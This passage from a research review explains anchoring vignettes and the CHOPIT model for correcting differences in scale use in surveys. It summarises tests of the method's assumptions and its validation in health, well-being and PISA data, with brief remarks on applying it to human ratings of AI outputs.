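The recoding discards some information and works only for people who rated the vignettes. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model, usually called CHOPIT (compound hierarchical ordered probit), that represents actual levels, perceptions and thresholds separately.

The actual level of respondent i is μᵢ, which depends on characteristics Xᵢ such as country, age and education:

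μᵢ = βXᵢ

The coefficients β show how much each characteristic raises or lowers the actual level, and are usually the researchers' main interest. If the survey has several questions on the same subject, the model can also include a term for each person to capture differences that these characteristics do not explain.

Respondents perceive their own level correctly on average, but with random error:

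Yᵢ* = μᵢ + error, with a standard deviation of 1

The model then turns perceptions into answers using thresholds that depend on personal characteristics Vᵢ, which can be the same as those in Xᵢ:

τᵢ₁ = γ₁Vᵢ

τᵢ₂ = τᵢ₁ + exp(γ₂Vᵢ), and so on for the higher thresholds

The coefficients γ describe how each characteristic moves the thresholds. The exponential function is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before it. On the five-point scale of political efficacy, a respondent answers "some say", the middle category, when Yᵢ* falls between τᵢ₂ and τᵢ₃.

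Perceptions of the vignettes follow a similar equation:

Zᵢⱼ* = θⱼ + error, with a standard deviation of σ

θⱼ is the actual level of the person in vignette j. It has no subscript i because it is the same for every respondent, and this is how vignette equivalence enters the model. To turn Zᵢⱼ* into an answer, the model uses the same thresholds, with the same coefficients γ, as for self-ratings. That is response consistency. A computer then searches for the values of β, γ, θ and σ that make the observed self-ratings and vignette ratings, taken together, most probable.

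### Why the model needs vignettes

Self-ratings alone are not enough to estimate both levels and thresholds. In the model, the probability that a person's answer is in category k or lower is Φ(τᵢₖ − μᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it depends only on the difference between the threshold τᵢₖ and the level μᵢ. If people in one country have levels 1 unit higher than people in another, and all their thresholds are 1 unit higher too, the two countries' answers will look the same.

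This problem is not specific to King's model. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) explains that researchers can't tell whether a difference between two groups' answers comes from their latent levels or their thresholds unless they make some assumption about the thresholds. Ordinary ordered probit assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. King's model would still produce estimates without vignettes, because the exponential function makes the higher thresholds respond to characteristics slightly differently from the levels. But those estimates would depend on the researchers' choice of mathematical form, and King and colleagues consider them dubious.

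Vignettes solve the problem because the people in them have the same levels whoever is rating them. If respondents in one country rate Moses's influence higher on average than respondents in another, the only explanation the model allows is that their thresholds are lower. Once the vignette ratings have determined γ, the self-ratings can determine β. In principle, one vignette is enough. Peracchi and Rossetti (2013), in *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, also treat comparing self-ratings as an identification problem of this kind. If both assumptions hold, the data contain more information than the model needs, and they use this extra information to test the assumptions jointly.

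King and colleagues checked their model on 1,000 simulated datasets in which one country had levels and thresholds 1 unit higher than the other. They found no difference between the countries with ordered probit, while their model recovered the difference of 1 almost exactly on average. Because they generated the data from the model itself, the simulation shows that the estimation works when the model's assumptions are true, but not how often they are true of real respondents.

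### Asking only some respondents

Because thresholds in the model depend on personal characteristics, researchers do not need vignette ratings from everyone. They can estimate γ from a random subset of respondents and use it to calculate the other respondents' thresholds from their characteristics. *Anchoring Vignettes* offers the "optimistic" guess that four vignettes, each rated by a different quarter of the respondents, may be enough, which would add the equivalent of one question per person.

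This saving depends on how well the characteristics predict thresholds. If a 40-year-old woman with a degree is much stricter than other women of her age and education, the model still gives her the same thresholds as them. To detect such cases, King and colleagues suggest checking whether vignette ratings and self-ratings are related among people with identical characteristics. If people who rate the vignettes higher also tend to rate themselves higher, their thresholds probably differ in ways the characteristics do not capture, and the model needs more variables.

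This could be a serious limitation when people rate AI outputs. In the safety ratings that Mishra and colleagues studied, two people from the same demographic group were hardly more likely to agree than two people from different groups. If differences in thresholds follow the same pattern, predicting thresholds from age, gender and ethnicity would leave most of those differences uncorrected. The simple recoding avoids this problem because it uses each person's own ratings of the anchors, and later models avoid it by estimating separate thresholds for each rater. Both approaches need anchor ratings from everyone whose scores they correct.

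### Mexico and China

King and colleagues tried both methods on the clean-water vignettes in a survey for the World Health Organization, completed in June 2002, with 430 respondents in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed the long-ruling PRI party in an election that observers widely judged free and fair. China had limited local democracy but nothing comparable. The researchers therefore expected Mexicans to have more political efficacy, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans.

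The recoding reversed the order of the countries. It also showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, who cannot vote and suffers in silence. Because no vignette described anyone with less influence than Moses, the recoding could not distinguish among these respondents. King and colleagues note that new vignettes would be most useful at the ends of the scale.

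The statistical models showed the same reversal after controlling for age, sex and education. Ordered probit, which assumes everyone has the same thresholds, put China 0.670 higher than Mexico (standard error 0.082), while the threshold model put it 0.364 lower (standard error 0.090). Both figures are in standard deviations of the random error in self-perception. The Chinese respondents had lower thresholds throughout the scale. Their threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 lower, so they were much more likely to call a small amount of influence "little say" than "no say at all".

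The corrected result matches what outsiders knew about the two political systems, although nobody had measured political efficacy independently in either country. King and colleagues did have an independent test for another comparison, of eyesight in China and Slovakia, and the correction again gave the expected order.

The Mexico–China result still depends on vignette equivalence. If the Chinese respondents imagined more responsive officials than the Mexicans did when they read about Alison and Moses, that too would have raised their vignette ratings, and the model's estimates of their thresholds would have been too low. There is some evidence that respondents understood the stories as the researchers intended. The model did not constrain the order of the five vignettes, and its estimates ran from Alison at the top to Moses at the bottom, as expected. But respondents in two countries can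 agree on the order of the vignettes and still perceive different levels.

The vignettes were also close together compared with the random error in how people perceived them. Their estimated levels ran from 0.621 for Moses to 1.284 for Alison, a span of about 0.66, while the error had a standard deviation of about 0.79. A respondent therefore has about a 28% chance of perceiving Moses as having more say than Alison. The levels for Alison and Imelda differ by only 0.09, so the chance of perceiving those two in the wrong order is about 47%.

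Errors of this size matter much more when correcting one person's ratings than when comparing countries, where they largely average out over hundreds of respondents. To adjust one person's ratings of AI outputs, a company would need anchors much further apart than these vignettes, or many more anchor ratings from each person.

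## Do survey respondents meet the method's two assumptions?

Early tests of vignette equivalence did little more than check whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. Later studies tested both assumptions more strictly, mostly in health surveys, where researchers can compare people's answers with measurements such as walking speed. Vignette equivalence has usually failed these tests, and the results for response consistency are mixed.

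### Testing response consistency

Vignette ratings show only which thresholds people use for the vignettes. To find out whether people use the same thresholds for themselves, researchers need separate evidence of respondents' actual levels. If two groups do equally well on thorough memory tests, but one reports "no" difficulty remembering things and the other reports "moderate" difficulty, the groups must have different thresholds for describing their own memory.

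Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test in *Slipping Anchor?* (2009). They estimated how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age and education, once from self-ratings combined with objective measures and once from vignette ratings. Each estimate gives a set of threshold coefficients (γ in the CHOPIT model), and the two sets should be equal if response consistency holds.

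This test needs objective measures that capture all the differences in health between the groups. If the memory tests miss a skill that graduates are good at, graduates will report fewer problems than their scores suggest, and researchers will mistake a real advantage for a difference in thresholds. The test also needs vignette equivalence, because without it the thresholds estimated from the vignettes are wrong. If the two sets of coefficients differ, any of the three assumptions may have failed.

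Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore added a weaker test that compares only the distances between thresholds. If the objective measures miss a group's health advantage, and that advantage is the same size at every level of health, all of the group's estimated thresholds shift by the same amount and the distances between them don't change. The distances also stay the same if a group sees every vignette as healthier, by the same amount, than other people do.

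But the weaker test can also miss inconsistency. Suppose graduates' thresholds are all 0.3 higher than other people's when they rate themselves, but only 0.1 higher when they rate vignettes. The distances between thresholds are the same in both kinds of rating, yet a correction based on the vignettes would be wrong by 0.2.

Another approach is to give people a vignette that secretly describes them. A respondent first answers detailed questions about, say, their sleep. Months later, they rate a hypothetical person whose sleep matches those answers. If they use the scale consistently, they should give this person the same rating they gave themselves, apart from random error. This approach needs no medical tests, but the vignette has to include everything the respondent considers when rating their own sleep.

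### Testing vignette equivalence

Ratings of a single vignette cannot show whether a group has stricter thresholds or perceives worse health in the description. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore compare two or more vignettes. If all respondents perceive each vignette's level of health in the same way, they must also perceive the same gap between any two vignettes.

They choose one vignette as a reference and let the perceived level of each of the others depend on the respondent's characteristics Xᵢ:

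Vᵢⱼ* = αⱼ + λⱼXᵢ + error

Here αⱼ is the gap between vignette j and the reference for a baseline group, and λⱼ measures how much that gap changes with each characteristic. Under vignette equivalence, every λⱼ is zero. The test works in any survey with at least two vignettes on the same subject and needs no objective measures.

Equal gaps are necessary for vignette equivalence, but they do not prove it. Suppose younger people perceive the health of two hypothetical people as 40 and 70 out of 100, and older people perceive it as 50 and 80. The gap is 30 for both groups, so the ratings pass the test. But older people see both hypothetical people as 10 points healthier, and the model would treat this as a difference in thresholds and wrongly adjust older people's self-ratings by 10 points. The vignette ratings alone cannot reveal this error, because a shift in all perceptions has the same effect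 on ratings as a shift in all thresholds.

Unequal gaps can also have more than one cause. The test assumes that each person uses the same thresholds for every vignette. People who judge some hypothetical patients more strictly than others could therefore fail it even if they perceive the descriptions identically. Bago d'Uva and colleagues point out that this would also be evidence against the correction, which depends on the same assumption.

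### Older people in England

Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied these tests to 2006–07 data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey of people aged 50 and over. They analysed answers about concentration and memory from 1,782 people, and about mobility from 1,280 people aged 60 or over. Respondents rated their own difficulty on a scale from "none" to "extreme" and then rated three vignettes on each topic.

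In the memory vignettes, Mary loses her keys or glasses once a week but finds them within five minutes, Sue often makes mistakes with new recipes, and Eve cannot concentrate for more than 15 minutes. In the mobility vignettes, Robert gets tired after walking a kilometre, Tom's swollen legs make it an effort to walk around his home, and David cannot climb stairs because he is obese.

The survey also included nine tests of mental ability, such as recalling ten words immediately and again after a delay, naming as many animals as possible in a minute, and answering questions about a medicine label. To measure mobility, interviewers timed respondents walking eight feet. Respondents also said whether they had difficulty with specific activities such as dressing, climbing stairs or picking up a small coin. These answers are self-reports, but Bago d'Uva and colleagues argue that yes/no questions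 about precisely defined tasks leave little room for differences in scale use.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the assumptions behind the test were true.

| Test | Memory and concentration | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency: equal thresholds | Rejected (p = 0.003) | Rejected (p < 0.001) |
| Response consistency: equal distances between thresholds | Not rejected (p = 0.287) | Rejected (p = 0.026) |
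| Vignette equivalence: equal gaps between vignettes | Rejected (p < 0.001) | Rejected (p = 0.001) |

The version published in 2011 reports the same overall conclusions. For mobility, the evidence is against both assumptions. For memory, the evidence against response consistency is less clear, because respondents did not perceive the memory vignettes in the same way and the first test could have failed for that reason alone.

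Results for particular groups help explain what went wrong. People under 65 who were not working reported more memory problems than their test scores suggested, but they were no stricter than others when rating Mary, Sue and Eve. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, because people may exaggerate their own health problems to justify not working but have no such reason to exaggerate a stranger's. Vignettes cannot correct for a motive that affects only self-ratings. However, the memory tests may have missed some ability that working people have more of, and the researchers found no similar pattern for mobility.

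The most educated respondents perceived a larger difference between Mary and Eve, the women in the vignettes, than people without qualifications did. The extra difference was about 0.65 standard deviations of the random error in perception, roughly a third of the average gap between the two women. Even so, the vignettes and the objective measures gave the same direction for education's effect on the thresholds.

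Bago d'Uva and colleagues think the method can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the tests are demanding and that researchers may be satisfied if the correction moves answers in the right direction. It did so for age and education, for both memory and mobility. But the size of the correction could still be wrong. Based on the objective measures, the threshold for "moderate" memory problems differed by 0.57 units between people aged 75 and over and people in their early fifties. The difference based on the vignettes was only 0.13, although both estimates are imprecise.

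For ethnicity, a correction based on the vignettes would even have gone in the wrong direction, increasing the error. White respondents seemed more optimistic about their own mobility than non-white respondents with similar objective results, but they rated the vignettes more pessimistically. However, only about 15 people in the mobility sample were not white, so this result is weak evidence about ethnic groups in general.

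### Vignettes that secretly describe the respondent

*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, 2011) tested response consistency with disguised descriptions of the respondents themselves. The respondents came from the American Life Panel, an internet panel of about 2,500 adults. Voňková, one of the four researchers, describes the experiment in detail in a doctoral thesis, *The Use of Subjective Survey Data* (2011).

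In December 2008, panel members rated their own health in several areas and answered more specific questions about each one. For sleep, these covered how long they took to fall asleep, how often they woke during the night and how rested they felt in the morning. In March 2009, a computer turned each person's answers into a vignette about someone else. A respondent who usually took half an hour to fall asleep might read about John, who also took half an hour and matched the respondent's other two answers. Respondents rated this vignette and two that did not match their answers, in random order, so that they would be less likely to recognise themselves.

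The researchers compared the distribution of self-ratings from December with the distribution of ratings for the matching vignettes. They repeated the comparison using only people who had seen the matching vignette before the other two on the same subject, because seeing the others first might have influenced how people rated the matching one.

| Area of health | All respondents | Matching vignette first | Estimated spread of vignette ratings (self-ratings = 1) |
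|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1.00 |
| Mobility | Different | No significant difference | 1.19 |
| Concentration and memory | Different | Different | 1.26 |
| Breathing | Different | Different | 1.18 |
| Mood | Different | Different | 1.01 |

Only sleep passed both comparisons. The result for mobility is harder to interpret, because only about a third of respondents would have seen the matching vignette first, and a smaller sample makes a difference harder to detect. Sleep may also have had an advantage because it always came first, before respondents had read any other vignettes.

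The largest differences were for concentration and breathing, where people rated the problems in the matching vignettes as more serious than their own. They may have judged themselves more leniently, but the vignettes may also have been incomplete, particularly for concentration. That vignette described how many names and news items the person remembered, how often they looked for their keys and how often they left something at home. A respondent might consider many other things when judging their own concentration.

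Details missing from a vignette can make the two distributions differ even if people use the same thresholds. People know more about their own health than a vignette contains, so their perception of the vignette probably has more random error. Suppose perceived problems follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and people report a problem if it is more than 1 above the average. About 16% will report one. If the standard deviation is 1.26, the estimate for concentration, the same threshold gives about 21%. More people are below the threshold than above it, so the extra error moves more ratings above it than below it.

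The last column of the table shows how much greater the spread would have to be to explain the variation in the ratings if the thresholds were identical. Voňková found that a greater spread usually accounted for only part of the shift towards worse ratings. It cannot explain the result for mood, where the estimated spread was almost the same as for self-ratings.

Kapteyn and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the answers and concluded that the biggest problem may be the experiment's additional assumptions, such as the assumption that the descriptions were complete. The experiment therefore supports response consistency for sleep but doesn't settle whether it holds for the other four areas.

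*The validity of anchoring vignettes*, a student thesis, used the same design with 48 students and asked about sleep, drinking and mood. In all three areas, the students on average rated their own health worse than the matching person's. The differences were at best marginally significant in some of the analyses, and the sample was small. But they were in the opposite direction from the American results for concentration and breathing, so the findings don't suggest a general bias toward leniency or strictness in self-ratings that researchers could subtract.

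### Comparing countries and social groups

*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest of these tests of vignette equivalence. It uses World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, including China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia and the United Kingdom. The surveys had five vignettes for each of eight areas of health, and about a quarter of the respondents rated the vignettes in any one area. The paper also uses data from 4,528 people in the United States' Health and Retirement Study, who rated three vignettes in each of five areas.

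They first checked whether respondents ranked the vignettes in the expected order, counting ties as correct. In the international surveys, the share of people with no misordered vignettes ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility, and it was below 60% in half of the 80 combinations of country and health area. The American shares were higher, from 71% to 91%, but American respondents rated three vignettes rather than five, so they had only three pairs to misorder instead of ten.

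Random error can also cause misorderings, and within each country the average perceived levels were usually in the expected order. Testing whether groups perceive the same gaps between vignettes is therefore more informative. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues used the test from *Slipping Anchor?* and rejected vignette equivalence in every area of health they tested, both internationally and in the United States. Because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, they also looked at the size of the differences.

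Some differences were very large. Among men under 50 who had completed only primary school, Russians perceived a gap of 4.51 units between the mildest and most severe descriptions of pain, while Mexicans perceived a gap of 1.29 units. One unit is the standard deviation of the random error in perception.

The Mexican result may come from the wording of the scale rather than from different ideas about pain. The worst category was "Extreme/Cannot do", and the researchers suspect that some Mexicans took "cannot do" to mean that they could not answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose this category for the most severe pain vignette, compared with 49% of respondents elsewhere. If people avoid one end of the scale, the vignettes will seem closer together.

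More random error in Mexicans' answers would have a similar effect. The model assumes the same amount of random error in every country, so if people in one country answer less consistently, all the gaps there appear smaller by the same proportion. The four Mexican gaps were 59% to 74% smaller than those in Ghana, which is close to that pattern.

But random error cannot explain the results for China. The gap between the mildest and most severe pain vignettes was about 9% larger in China than in Ghana, while the gap between the two most severe vignettes was more than twice Ghana's. A difference in random error would have changed both gaps by the same proportion. Chinese and Ghanaian respondents must have perceived the descriptions differently or used different thresholds for different vignettes, and either would undermine the correction.

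Differences also appeared within countries. In the United States, white men under 60 without a degree or high school diploma perceived a gap of 2.56 between the mildest and most severe pain vignettes, compared with 3.65 for those with a graduate degree. Black and Hispanic respondents perceived smaller gaps than white respondents who were otherwise similar.

Some comparisons had better results. Ghana and South Africa passed the test for mobility, and France and the Netherlands passed it for sleep and self-care. When Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues compared only men and women, they found no significant violation in four of the eight areas. A country's level of development did not predict how its respondents perceived the vignettes.

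*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* also shows that whether the assumptions hold depends on which groups are compared. In eight African and Asian countries, older people's ratings of mobility and memory violated both assumptions in comparisons between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in India and most of the African countries, but not in Tanzania or most of the Asian countries. Researchers therefore cannot assume that vignettes that work in one population will work in another.

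Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues found more support for response consistency, but their test was less strict. They had suitable objective measures only for eyesight and mobility, and only in six countries. They plotted the thresholds estimated from these measures next to those estimated from the vignettes and compared them by eye. The two sets were spaced very similarly in the combined sample and in most countries, although the thresholds for eyesight clearly differed in Russia.

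To compare the two sets of thresholds, the researchers had to convert them to the same units and shift one set up or down until they lined up. The graphs would therefore look the same even if people judged themselves more strictly than others by the same amount at every threshold. The comparison supports response consistency in the spacing of the thresholds, but it does not show whether people place the whole scale at the same level for themselves and for others.

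### How people think about vignettes

Interviews can help explain why people use the scale inconsistently. Au and Lorgelly (2014), in *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons*, wrote vignettes for the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire covering five aspects of health. Participants completed an online survey and then explained in interviews how they had chosen their ratings.

Some respondents did not rate themselves and the vignettes in the same way. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues report that young people they interviewed had trouble imagining someone their own age with certain problems, such as difficulty walking. Some also used a different scale for themselves because they thought they tolerated minor ailments better than the average person. King and colleagues had worried about this kind of double standard.

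Participants were more consistent when they imagined themselves in the hypothetical person's state of health. They were also more consistent when the vignettes described a person's overall health rather than a single aspect, such as pain. How people explain their ratings in interviews may differ from how they chose them, but these findings suggest changes that researchers can test in experiments.

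### Can better vignettes fix the problem?

Most researchers who found violations want to keep the method. They argue that the vignettes were badly designed and that better ones could meet the assumptions. Bago d'Uva and colleagues blame vague phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work", which people may interpret as differently as they do the answer categories. They recommend describing exactly what a person can do and how often problems occur.

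Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues describe an earlier study of drinking among students in Ireland. Its vignettes gave the number of drinks each person had in a night, and the students rated the drinking on a scale from "mild" to "extreme". Including a number in the description makes it easier to believe that everyone perceives the same level.

People can interpret even a precisely worded vignette differently. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, considered the person who could run 20 km unhealthy. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suspect similar problems in the World Health Organization's vignettes. One described pain from using a computer too much, which may mean different things where computer work is common and where it is rare. Four of the vignettes about eyesight mentioned reading, although literacy rates differ greatly between the countries. Accurate translation would not remove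 these differences, so the researchers recommend working with experts on local cultures and testing each vignette in interviews.

Some experimental evidence suggests that redesigning vignettes helps with response consistency. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared written vignettes with pictures in a cross-cultural experiment. With pictures, respondents distinguished the levels of health better and seemed to use the scale more consistently when rating themselves and the vignettes. They also took much less time. But different groups still interpreted the pictures differently, so vignette equivalence remained a problem.

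Other changes have had less success. Researchers often match the age and sex of the person in the vignette to the respondent's, hoping that respondents will judge that person by the same standards they use for themselves. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, found that this matching sometimes seemed to have no effect.

Changing a vignette to better meet one assumption can make the other harder to meet. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of how patients rate their quality of life over time, explains that a detailed description helps everyone perceive the same level, but each added detail can make the hypothetical patient less like the respondent. Respondents may then find it harder to empathise with that patient and may judge them by a different standard than they use for themselves. The vignettes mostly seemed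 to meet both assumptions in small pretests, but problems in the main study led the researchers to question whether the method was reliable for their purpose.

One compromise is to describe general aspects of health without naming a disease. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a recent Swedish study, used four such vignettes, with topics such as tiredness, pain and enjoyment of life. The researchers chose them because Grol-Prokopczyk had argued that general vignettes are less likely than disease-specific ones to violate either assumption.

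Like *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, Bago d'Uva and colleagues favour presenting the vignettes before the self-rating. Voňková cautions that self-ratings collected this way may no longer be comparable with those from surveys without vignettes, and that researchers could not use thresholds estimated from a vignettes-first survey to correct answers from people who had not seen the vignettes first.

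Better wording cannot repair data already collected with vignettes that failed. Researchers also cannot simply remove the bad vignettes, because the test for equal gaps does not identify them. The choice of reference vignette is arbitrary, and a different choice makes different vignettes look wrong. Where the violations are large, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues provisionally recommend using the original self-ratings instead. Someone who knows the local language and culture may be able to guess the direction of the bias in the original ratings, but it is much harder to guess after a faulty correction.

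## Do corrected answers come closer to independent measurements?

Even if the assumptions hold only roughly, the practical test is whether corrected answers agree better than raw ones with an independent measurement. Researchers can rarely run this test, because they mostly use vignettes for qualities they can't measure any other way. The best evidence concerns eyesight, height and weight.

### Eyesight in China and Slovakia

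King and colleagues compared eyesight in World Health Organization surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Respondents used a five-point scale, from "none" to "extreme/cannot do", to rate how much difficulty they'd had in the last 30 days recognising someone they knew from across a road. A random half also rated eight vignettes. In one, Angela recognises faces from 10 metres away but needs glasses to read newsprint.

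Interviewers also gave a random half of the respondents an eye-chart test, in which people say which way a series of shrinking letter Es face. The score is the distance from which a person with normal vision would see as well as the respondent does from 6 metres, so a higher score means worse vision, as do higher numbers in all three rows of the table.

| | Slovakia | China | How much worse in China (standard error) |
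|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart, in metres | 8.0 | 10.8 | 2.8 (0.45) |
| Uncorrected answers | 0.660 | 0.673 | 0.013 (0.053) |
| Corrected answers | 0.286 | 0.749 | 0.463 (0.053) |

The eye chart showed clearly worse vision in China than in Slovakia. King and colleagues note that glasses were not generally available in China. The uncorrected answers showed practically no difference between the two countries. The vignettes indicated that Slovaks had stricter standards and so reported more difficulty at the same level of eyesight. After the model adjusted for this, the answers also showed worse vision in China.

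This is better evidence than the comparison of political efficacy in Mexico and China, which had no independent measurement. It shows that raw answers can hide a real difference between countries and that vignettes can recover it. But comparing two countries tests little more than the direction of the correction, which a method that moved answers at random would get right half the time. The small standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling people and doesn't account for having only one pair of countries.

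The size of the correction remains untested because the eye chart and the model use different units. Its accuracy for individuals is also untested, because subtracting the same amount from every Slovak answer would have produced the same gap between the countries, even if some Slovaks were much stricter than others.

Physical tests aren't always a reliable standard either. King and colleagues point out that survey interviewers are trained to ask about attitudes, not to examine people. In the researchers' preliminary trials of tests for other outcomes, some versions had more error than the uncorrected self-ratings.

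### Height, weight and calibration questions

A more recent project checked corrections against physical measurements across individuals in one country. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, surveyed 3,358 people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The respondents rated their happiness, life satisfaction and other aspects of their lives from 0 to 100. They also answered 18 calibration questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes, and others were purely visual, such as how dark a circle is.

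Readers may fill in a vignette's missing details from their own lives. The visual questions avoid this problem because judging a circle doesn't require imagining a stranger's circumstances. But a person may use the scale differently for circles than for happiness. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is general, meaning that it carries over from one subject to another. Calibration questions on unrelated subjects can correct only that part.

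They describe each person's general scale use with two numbers. The "shifter" is how far a person's ratings tend to lie above or below other people's, and the "stretcher" is how widely that person spreads them. Leaving out some details, the model is

rating = shifter + stretcher × level on a common scale + random error

This is the same idea as King's formula for two vignettes on a fine scale, but it allows for random error and uses more questions. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in the stretcher (how widely people spread their ratings) was persistent, compared with about 55% of the variation in the shifter (how high they rated).

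To test the correction, the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. They calculated a coefficient for how strongly the two answers were related, with both in standard deviations. The coefficient would be 1 if differences in scale use and random error were the only reasons for a mismatch. The correction raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Ratings of air quality, crime and family financial support also matched their objective counterparts better after correction.

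These large improvements don't come only from making people's scales comparable. The researchers divided the corrected ratings by an estimate of how much people would differ without either scale-use differences or random error. Dividing by a smaller number raises the coefficient even if people's relative positions stay the same. For example, halving the variance would by itself raise the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.69. In the well-being questions, the correction reduced the variance by more than half, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from random error. If the height ratings are similar, much of the improvement came from allowing for random error. This helps estimate how strongly two things are related, but it doesn't identify which individuals rated themselves too high.

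Benjamin and colleagues show that with only a few calibration questions, an estimate of one person's corrected well-being is biased and noisy. Their methods therefore estimate group averages, variances and relationships between variables.

The results come from the paper's December 2023 revision. In November 2025, The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two evaluations that praised the method but questioned the evidence for it. One reviewer, Alberto Prati, asked how well it works with only two or three calibration questions, which is all most surveys have room for. The other, Caspar Kaiser, asked for more diverse and reliable samples. The researchers replied that they were still finishing a revision, which will add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample.

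### Teachers in 64 school systems

The largest application in education is the 2012 round of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds around the world. Within countries, students who reported more confidence and motivation in mathematics tended to do slightly better at it, but countries with higher average reported confidence and motivation had lower average scores. An analysis of the 2012 field trial found that correcting the answers with anchoring vignettes made the country-level relationship positive too.

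*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) examined the main study of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Students rated how much support their mathematics teacher gave and how well the teacher managed the class. For each topic, they also rated three hypothetical teachers on the same four-point agreement scale. For the first topic, the most supportive teacher sets homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations, while the least supportive sets it once a week and never returns the answers in time.

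The researchers recoded each answer relative to the student's own vignette ratings. The results changed considerably:

| | Raw answers | Recoded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top five for teacher support | Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore, Indonesia | Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore, Chinese Taipei |
| Link between teacher support and mathematics | −0.020 | 0.100 |
| Link between classroom management and mathematics | 0.047 | 0.114 |

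The links are standardised regression coefficients. The recoded column uses two of the three vignettes. With all three, the link for classroom management rose further, to 0.184.

He and colleagues also tested whether the questions worked the same way across countries. Comparing country averages requires scalar invariance, which means that students who perceive the same level of support must, on average, give the same answer to each question wherever they live. When the researchers treated the answers as ordered categories, the recoded teacher-support answers met this condition, but the raw ones did not. For classroom management, only one of four versions of the recoding met it, and only marginally. When they treated the answers as continuous numbers, the recoded answers did not meet it for either topic.

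He and colleagues consider the results promising, partly because they fit earlier research on good teaching. However, a mathematics score doesn't measure teacher support the way an eye chart measures eyesight. Students in one country could have less supportive teachers and still do better at mathematics because of private tutoring or a more demanding curriculum. A link that becomes positive after correction therefore matches researchers' expectations but doesn't prove that the corrected answers are more accurate.

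### Can the recoding create its own success?

The recoding can also produce such improvements when it corrects nothing. In *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*, von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2017) show that it raises both the correlations between adjusted answers and Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. This happens whether or not the method's assumptions hold, and even if the original answers are random numbers.

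In a simplified version of the correction, researchers subtract a vignette rating from each answer, which can make unrelated answers correlate. Suppose a person gives two answers, y₁ and y₂, and a vignette rating, v, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. The corrected answers, y₁ − v and y₂ − v, each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both contain v. Their correlation is therefore 1/2, although the original answers were uncorrelated. If someone rates the vignette carelessly, the same error enters all their corrected answers and makes them look more consistent than they are.

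The same thing can happen with an outside measure such as mathematics scores. If the original answer is uncorrelated with the scores but the vignette rating correlates with them at −0.3, the corrected answer will correlate with them at about 0.21. This increase would be a real improvement if the vignette rating reflected a standard that had also distorted the original answer, but an artefact if it reflected how well students had read the vignette.

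There are signs of such an artefact in PISA. Students who put the support vignettes in the wrong order scored 454 points in mathematics on average, and the others scored 481. Countries with higher mathematics scores also rated the least supportive teacher more harshly (a correlation of 0.65), but their ratings of the most supportive teacher were hardly different from those of other countries (0.08). A stricter standard throughout the scale should have lowered both ratings. Careless or confused reading explains the pattern at least as well, because random answers pull the average rating of a bad teacher towards the middle of the scale and make a country look lenient. Countries where students disagreed more about that teacher also had lower mathematics scores, as this explanation would predict. Differing standards could still explain the pattern, though, if they differ only at the lower end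 of the scale.

The treatment of misordered vignettes could add to the problem. Students who misordered the vignettes had a range of possible positions, and He and colleagues used the highest one when they analysed mathematics scores. On the original scale, high numbers meant disagreeing that a teacher was supportive. If the recoded scale kept that direction, as the description suggests, this choice assigned low teacher support to students who also did worse in mathematics. That alone would make the link between teacher support and mathematics scores more positive. It might also help explain why Albania, where 63% of students misordered the support vignettes, fell out of the top five. The comparability tests gave similar results with the lowest possible position, but the researchers used only the highest for the link with mathematics.

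The recoding also weakened the links between these two scales and students' reports of how their teachers taught, which He and colleagues did not recode. They think the recoding removed response habits that all the scales shared. Random error in the vignette ratings would also have weakened the links.

PISA's developers had vignettes for only two scales but applied anchoring to many more. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* examines 12 of these scales and finds that the anchored answers form different underlying dimensions from the unanchored ones. Ratings of hypothetical teachers may be a poor guide to how students use the scale when they describe their own motivation, and He and colleagues advise caution about applying anchoring this way. They also criticise the teacher-support vignettes for being mainly about homework, which the questions about students'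 own teachers hardly cover.

### Corrections with nothing to check them against

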